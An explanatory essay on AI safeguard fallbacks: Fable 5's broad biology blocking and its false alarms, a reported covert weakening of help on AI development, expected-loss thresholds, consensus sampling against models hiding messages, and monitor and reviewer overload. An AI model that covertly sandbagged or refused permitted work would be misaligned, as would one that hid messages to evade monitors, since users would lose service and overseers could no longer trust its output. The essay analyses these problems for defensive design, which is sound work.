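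Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology requests at first. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expected many false alarms but judged that waiting for a better classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months. The broad safeguards let people use Fable 5 for everything else in the meantime.

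Users complained at once. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A different safeguard drew the angriest reaction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately made the model give weaker help with some advanced AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After critics called it "secret sabotage", the company apologized and said it would make the restriction visible.

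Hiding a restriction makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who sees a notice can use another tool, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on the mistake. Anthropic's restriction affected only a small share of traffic, but every user working on AI had reason to wonder whether an answer was the model's best.

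On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, now the newer Opus 5. Fable 5.1, released in September, reduced cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

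The 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research with both good and bad uses, but it doesn't give the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers missed. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the new classifier is simply better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or whether Anthropic also accepted more misses. If it is simply better, users gained a great deal with no loss of safety. If Anthropic accepted more misses, the benefit depends on how many. A detailed breakdown could help attackers find weak points, so there is a case for withholding it, but an overall miss rate would reveal much less.

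### What the average leaves out

The fallback's cost to users also depends heavily on what they do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, a newsletter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers scored Fable 5 at launch. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and another in which every block counted as a failure:

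| Test | With fallback | Blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changed, because few of its questions triggered the safeguards. But on GPQA Diamond, the model fell from second place to 94th. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its safeguards barely reduced the model's usefulness, even though scientists were losing access to the new model for much of their work. Spain's measure spreads its cost much more evenly, because consumers pay in proportion to the electricity they buy.

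The science scores also show how much better a fallback can be than a refusal. Opus 4.8 correctly answered many questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and these made up about 38% of all the questions in the test. A slightly weaker model was usually good enough for multiple-choice science questions, but it may be less adequate for long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. Some of this difference may be because the diverted tasks were harder. Nobody outside Anthropic could measure the full loss, because the version of the model without these safeguards was not publicly available.

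### When to hand a request over

A company can decide when to use a fallback by comparing two expected losses. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, L the harm if the main model answers a dangerous request, and v the value the user loses if the fallback answers instead. If the fallback prevents the harm, the company should hand over the request when

```
p · L  >  v
```

With L at $5 million and v at $0.50, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 10 million. A classifier would still have to hand over a request it rates as 99.999% likely to be harmless, so a sensible safeguard against a very large harm produces mostly false alarms.

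If the fallback itself could cause harm L₀ on a dangerous request, the left side becomes p·(L − L₀). The comparison works for a robot as well as for a chatbot. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, study robots that act when they are confident and otherwise defer to a fallback. They choose the confidence threshold τ that minimizes

```
J(τ) = Cerr · Risk(τ) · Cov(τ) + Cdef · ( 1 − Cov(τ) )
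```

Here Cov is the share of tasks the robot does itself, Risk is the share of those it gets wrong, Cerr is the cost of a mistake and Cdef is the cost of deferring. On one set of video data, the system was wrong 36.5% of the time when it acted on everything, and 19.9% of the time when it acted only on the tenth of cases in which it was most confident. If deferring costs 1 unit, the average cost per case is:

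| Cost of a mistake | Act on everything | Act on the most confident tenth | Always defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 20 units | 7.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The same system should always act in the first row and always defer in the second. Gaus and colleagues compared seven ways of measuring confidence and found that they led to nearly identical decisions at the same deferral rate. The choice of threshold mattered much more. In a simple simulation of a robot passing through a narrow gap, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the robot acted on its own more often.

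All of this works only if the confidence score tracks the danger. Below a certain level of accuracy, which differed between datasets, the scores did not reliably show which predictions were wrong. They were also little better than chance at recognizing kinds of activity absent from the training data. The threshold rule has the same weakness for AI services. If the classifier mistakes a new kind of attack for a harmless request, p will be far too low, and the request will reach the main model whatever threshold the company has calculated.

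### How many misses a company can accept

An invented case shows what Anthropic's missing figure would reveal. Suppose a service receives a million requests, one of which is dangerous and would cause a loss of $5 million if the main model answered it. Each false alarm costs $0.50 in lost usefulness. The company replaces its classifier with one that reduces false alarms by 85%, the same proportion as in Anthropic's biology update:

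| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.75% |
| False alarms | 50,000 | 7,500 |
| Cost of false alarms | $25,000 | $3,750 |

The change saves $21,250. Each percentage point by which the catch rate falls adds $50,000 to the expected loss, so the change pays only if the catch rate falls by less than

```
21,250 / 5,000,000 = 0.425 percentage points
```

If the old classifier caught 99% of dangerous requests, the new one has to catch more than 98.575% to be better overall. A new classifier that cuts false alarms by 85% can therefore be worse overall if it misses just one more dangerous request in every 200.

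The company can test for a fall this small. It could take dangerous requests that the old classifier caught and run the new one on them. By the 3/n rule, about 700 such requests without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the catch rate has fallen by less than 0.425 points. Red Eléctrica has no comparable test, because it can't create hundreds of voltage emergencies to see how many the extra plants prevent. But the test requests have to resemble those of real attackers, who will look for whatever the new rules let through. The number needed also grows with the possible loss:

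| Loss from one dangerous request | Largest acceptable fall in the catch rate | Test requests needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 4.25 points | 70 |
| $5 million | 0.425 points | 700 |
| $500 million | 0.00425 points | 70,000 |

A biological weapon could cause a loss far larger than the one in the last row, and no company is likely to have enough realistic test requests. Both points make Anthropic's cautious launch easier to defend. In the invented case, sending all million requests to a harmless fallback would cost $500,000, which is still cheaper than using the old classifier if it catches less than 90.5% of dangerous requests. A company that doesn't yet know its classifier's catch rate therefore has a reason to start by blocking a whole subject.

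The $0.50 is an average, which is misleading here too, because someone curious about how vaccines work may lose a few cents from a weaker answer while a drug developer may lose days. The company can treat them differently if it knows who is asking. Suppose it verifies a laboratory and concludes that a request from there has only a 1 in 100 million chance of being dangerous. The expected harm is then $0.05, so under the rule the main model should answer. Anthropic has since introduced a program that gives verified life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. The gain depends on how good the verification is, since an attacker with a stolen account would get the same access.

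### Withholding an answer when models disagree

A classifier can miss a dangerous answer, and sometimes no inspection of the answer would reveal the danger. For example, a model could hide a message in an ordinary picture or a security flaw in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing several models instead, and giving no answer when they don't sufficiently agree.

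The method uses k models, of which the company assumes that at least s are safe without knowing which. It works as follows:

1. A program picks one of the models at random and has it write an answer.
2. The program calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given that exact answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
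4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and the company assumes that two are safe. If the models would give a particular answer with probabilities of 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%, the program accepts it 90% of the time. Suppose instead that one model has hidden a message in an answer that it would give 10% of the time, and that the other two would each give once in a billion times. The program accepts that answer only about three times in 100 million.

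Kalai and colleagues prove that for any kind of unsafe answer,

```
chance of an unsafe answer  ≤  R · (average chance among the s safest models)
```

Raising R makes the service more useful, because the program abstains less often, but weakens this guarantee. How often it abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much of their probability they place on the same answers. If the two safe models overlap by 20%, the limits are:

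| Maximum attempts, R | Chance of abstaining, at most | Risk compared with the safe models, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 times |
| 5 | 59% | 5 times |
| 10 | 35% | 10 times |
| 20 | 12% | 10 times |

The risk stops growing at ten times because this much overlap limits how much an unsafe model can influence the result. A tenfold risk is acceptable if the safe models almost never give a dangerous answer, but the guarantee would be poor if each of them did so 5% of the time.

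In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at each setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to 0% with four. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two safe sources used the same image model and so overlapped completely.

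Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that answers from separate language models may overlap very little, especially long ones, because there are so many ways to write the same thing. The program would then abstain almost every time. The method suits short answers with few alternatives, such as a chemical formula or a decision to approve a payment. It also needs enough models that are safe on the same request. A trick that gets past the safeguards of most models would defeat it, which is a real concern because current models make correlated errors. The guarantee covers one request at a time, so the risk adds up over many requests.

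### When a fallback fails

Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as safe. That is reasonable for a picture nobody urgently needs, but less so for a power grid or a moving car. When Gaus and colleagues changed the fallback in the robot simulation from waiting to driving straight ahead, collisions and costs rose substantially. Their cost formula would not have predicted this, because it assigns every deferral a fixed cost regardless of what happens afterward.

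A fallback also has to act in time:

```
time to notice + time to switch  <  time until the harm is irreversible
```

On the day of Spain's blackout, the operator called on another gas plant too late for it to start. Keeping such plants running cuts the switching time almost to zero, which is much of what Spain is paying for. An AI agent can do harm faster than a monitor can respond. If it deletes 100 accounts a second and the monitor takes 30 seconds to detect it, 3,000 accounts are gone before the fallback begins. The company can either keep backups, which make the harm reversible, or require approval before the agent deletes anything. Requiring approval delays every deletion, including the harmless ones.

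For a chatbot, the harm can be irreversible as soon as text reaches the user. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier blocks Fable 5's answer while it is still being sent, the text already sent stays on the screen and the fallback model continues from there. This is convenient when the block is a false alarm, but if the request was dangerous, the user has already received any harmful detail that came before the block. Holding back the whole answer until a final check would prevent this but make every user wait longer.

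Some fallbacks arrive in time but are too weak. They may help the user too little, as when a less capable model gives a patient a worse explanation of a test result, or they may not reduce the danger enough. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback, and describes Opus 5 as capable but without Fable 5's level of biological ability. A more capable fallback serves users better after a false alarm, but it may also be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic therefore has to test the fallback's dangerous abilities at each upgrade, since improving v can make L₀ worse.

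Reviewers' capacity is a further limit. Suppose ten reviewers can each check 30 actions an hour, which is enough to keep up with the 240 actions an hour that monitors normally flag. If a faulty update raises the number to 900, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after two hours a newly flagged action has to wait four hours. The surge occurs because many copies of the agent fail together, which is when the company most needs the reviewers. Review capacity may therefore be unavailable where it is needed, just as a congested power line can keep reserve power from reaching the area that needs it.

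When Opus 4.8 was overloaded or had reached its usage limit, Fable 5's system returned a refusal instead of letting the main model answer. This denied the user service but kept the protection in place. A company that let unreviewed actions through after a time limit would keep its service running but lose its protection during the surge. Refusing is the better default when the possible harm is large and the user can wait, but it is a bad one if the AI is controlling something that can't safely stop.

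Software can also fail to call the fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers must request it in every call to Fable 5, and that features such as retry buttons often omit the request. If several agents work together, only the one whose request was blocked moves to the weaker model, so one block does not make the whole group more cautious, though each agent still has its own checks.

Operators can find many of these faults only by using the fallback before an emergency. In October 2026, Spain's regulator warned that the process for restoring power after a blackout had never been fully tested, and called for closer control of the power stations responsible for the restart (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A full test would mean cutting off power to the country, so operators rely on partial tests. An AI company can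 rehearse much more easily, for example by sending a random 1% of ordinary requests to the fallback, or by flagging 900 harmless actions in an hour to see how long the reviewers take. It can repeat such drills after every change of model, because earlier results may no longer apply.
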